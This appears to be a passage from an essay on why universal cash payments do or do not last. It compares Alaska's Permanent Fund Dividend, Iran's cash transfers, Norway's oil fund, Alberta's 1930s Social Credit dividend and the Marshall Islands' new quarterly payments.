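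In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the legislature had to approve the money each year like any other spending. Yearly budget negotiations have set the amount ever since, and it has always been less than the formula would give, according to Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. In 2019 residents got $1,606 each instead of about $2,910.

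In October 2026 Alaska began paying nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, estimates that the dividend formula would have paid each person roughly $3,900 (*PFD cuts leave money on the table*, 2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,400 in today's money.

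The cuts did not happen because the fund was failing. In its latest fiscal year, it sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose. This year's dividend checks cost about a fifth of that $3.8 billion. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so legislators who wanted to restore the full dividend would probably have to introduce one or cut services. Reducing the dividend avoids both, but it takes as much from a cleaner as from a surgeon. Even the reduced dividend matters to people without investments. Keithley calculates that between 2010 and 2024 it raised the investment share of income for the poorer 90% of households from 3.2% to 7.1%.

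Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, according to *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). That equals about eight years of checks at the 2026 amount, but less than three years at the amount set by the formula.

The dividend doesn't seem to have made Alaskans stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs. But nobody could live on the dividend, so we can't infer much from this about what people would do with a payment large enough to replace a wage.

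Iran's program came closer to sharing out energy, because it replaced cheap fuel with equal cash payments. For decades the government kept fuel prices low, which helped people with large cars and houses most. In December 2010 it quadrupled the basic price of gasoline, raised other energy prices and the price of bread, and began paying 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for nearly every person in the country. The payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income, a much larger share than Alaska's dividend.

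The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared surveys of the same households from before and after the payments began and found no general fall in work. Some people in their twenties worked less, while some service workers increased their hours, perhaps because the cash helped them expand a business.

The payment stayed the same in rials, so inflation could reduce its value without a vote in parliament. Consumer prices more than doubled by 2014, and by 2020 the payment bought less than a fifth of what it had at the start. Sanctions and a falling currency caused much of the inflation, but the program also cost more than the higher energy prices brought in, so the government had to cover the difference from other sources. When it asked better-off people to give up the payment in 2014, only about 2.4 million did, while some 73 million signed up again. In 2022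 the government introduced larger payments for most households but left out the richest.

Norway uses its oil wealth to help pay for pensions, schools and hospitals instead of sending people checks. It taxes oil profits at 78%, owns large stakes in oil fields, and puts the proceeds into a fund that invests abroad. Parliament may use the money only through the budget and aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation. Drago and Laine value the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, so 3% comes to more than $9,000 per person a year.

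*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway as a counterexample to the view that resource wealth harms democracy. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that many countries could copy it. Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and an independent press when it found oil. It still depends on its workers, who produce most of its goods and services outside the oil industry and pay much of its taxes.

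In Alberta, the Social Credit party won power in August 1935 after promising each adult a dividend of $25 a month. The dividend would have cost about $120 million a year for roughly 400,000 adults, several times the province's revenue. The new government planned to create the money, but under Canada's constitution only the federal government could regulate currency and banks. Federal officials blocked Alberta's main banking laws, and in 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the program.

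The province did issue scrip. In August 1936 it began paying some road workers in "prosperity certificates" worth a dollar each. The holder had to stick a one-cent stamp on each certificate every week. After two years, the stamps would have brought in $1.04, enough to redeem the certificate and pay for printing it. But 1% a week was more than four times the charge in Wörgl, and many shops refused the certificates. Even the province did not accept them for all its taxes. It withdrew them within about a year.

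Social Credit won the next eight elections anyway and stayed in office until 1971. Its only equal payments were one of $20 in 1957 and one of $17.50 in 1958, after Alberta had struck oil. Voters may have blamed Ottawa for the broken promise, and full employment made the dividend less urgent. Still, the case weakens the argument that elections alone will force a government to pay.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country, began paying every resident citizen $200 every three months in November 2025. If 40,000 people collect the money, the program costs $32 million a year, or about 2.5% of a trust fund worth more than $1.3 billion. The fund could probably sustain that, although the country also needs it to pay for public services. Recipients can choose a bank deposit, a check or a digital token backed by US government bonds. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no country had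 yet adopted a UBI permanently. The Marshall Islands may become the first, but its program is too new to have been through a serious budget crisis or a change of government.

### What seems to make a payment last

Linking payments to prices protects them from neglect. In Supplemental Security Income, the US benefit with the frozen savings limit, Congress linked the payment to prices but not the limit. The maximum payment for a single person rose from $368 a month in 1989 to $994 in 2026, roughly matching inflation. The savings limit would be more than $5,000 today if it had risen at the same rate. Politicians can let inflation erode a fixed payment without acting, but they have to vote to cut an indexed one. Alaska's formula offered similar protection by raising payments with the fund's earnings, but legislators openly overrode it every year.

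A fund also helps, because the payment then doesn't depend on finding new tax revenue each year. Alberta had no fund and paid nothing. The funds in Alaska and Norway have survived for decades and grown much larger than the original deposits. But public funds can fail. In about 1990, the Pacific island of Nauru had a fund from phosphate mining worth more than A$1 billion, and by 2004 it had lost nearly all of it through bad investments, borrowing and overspending. A government can also take the fund's income away from citizens while leaving the fund intact, as Alaska has partly done.

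Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal but not the dividend. Legislators have not spent the principal in fifty years, but they reduced the dividend as soon as money ran short. Inflation can still erode the principal. The state normally moves some earnings into it to prevent this, but it has skipped the transfer for two years running, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). At 3% inflation, two missed transfers reduce the real value of the protected part by about 6%. The earnings remain in the fund, but in an account that legislators can spend from by an ordinary vote. To protect an income, a constitution would therefore have to specify the payment itself and how it rises. That would make the promise credible, but it would also make the payment harder to cut in a real emergency.

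Having many recipients seems to make a payment hard to abolish but not hard to shrink. In 1999, 83% of Alaskan voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Seventeen years later their governor did much the same by veto, and the dividend has continued at a lower level. In Iran, tens of millions of people kept receiving a payment that soon bought very little. Recipients notice when a check stops, but they may find it harder to organize against a smaller one, especially if the alternative is a new tax. Norway avoids an annual fight over checks by paying for services. Its citizens would notice a closed hospital, but they could not easily tell how much of the fund's income each of them was receiving.

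These patterns come from a few places that differ in wealth, size and government, so they don't prove that any particular rule made a payment last. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that redistribution lasts only as long as people keep defending it politically, and nothing in these cases contradicts that. In every case, someone also still needed the people receiving the payments. Alaskan employers competed for workers throughout the years of cuts, and Iran's government needed people to run its factories and serve in its army.

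The Marshall Islanders' income depends least on their own labor, but they can bargain because they control a place that a richer country wants. The United States contributes to their fund partly to compensate for its nuclear tests there and partly because it wants military access to the islands, including a missile range at Kwajalein Atoll. People who had neither useful labor nor a share of anything scarce would be in a weaker position than the recipients of any of these payments. Even Alaskans, who had jobs, votes and a constitutional fund, lost more than two-thirds of the dividend they were due by law in 2026.
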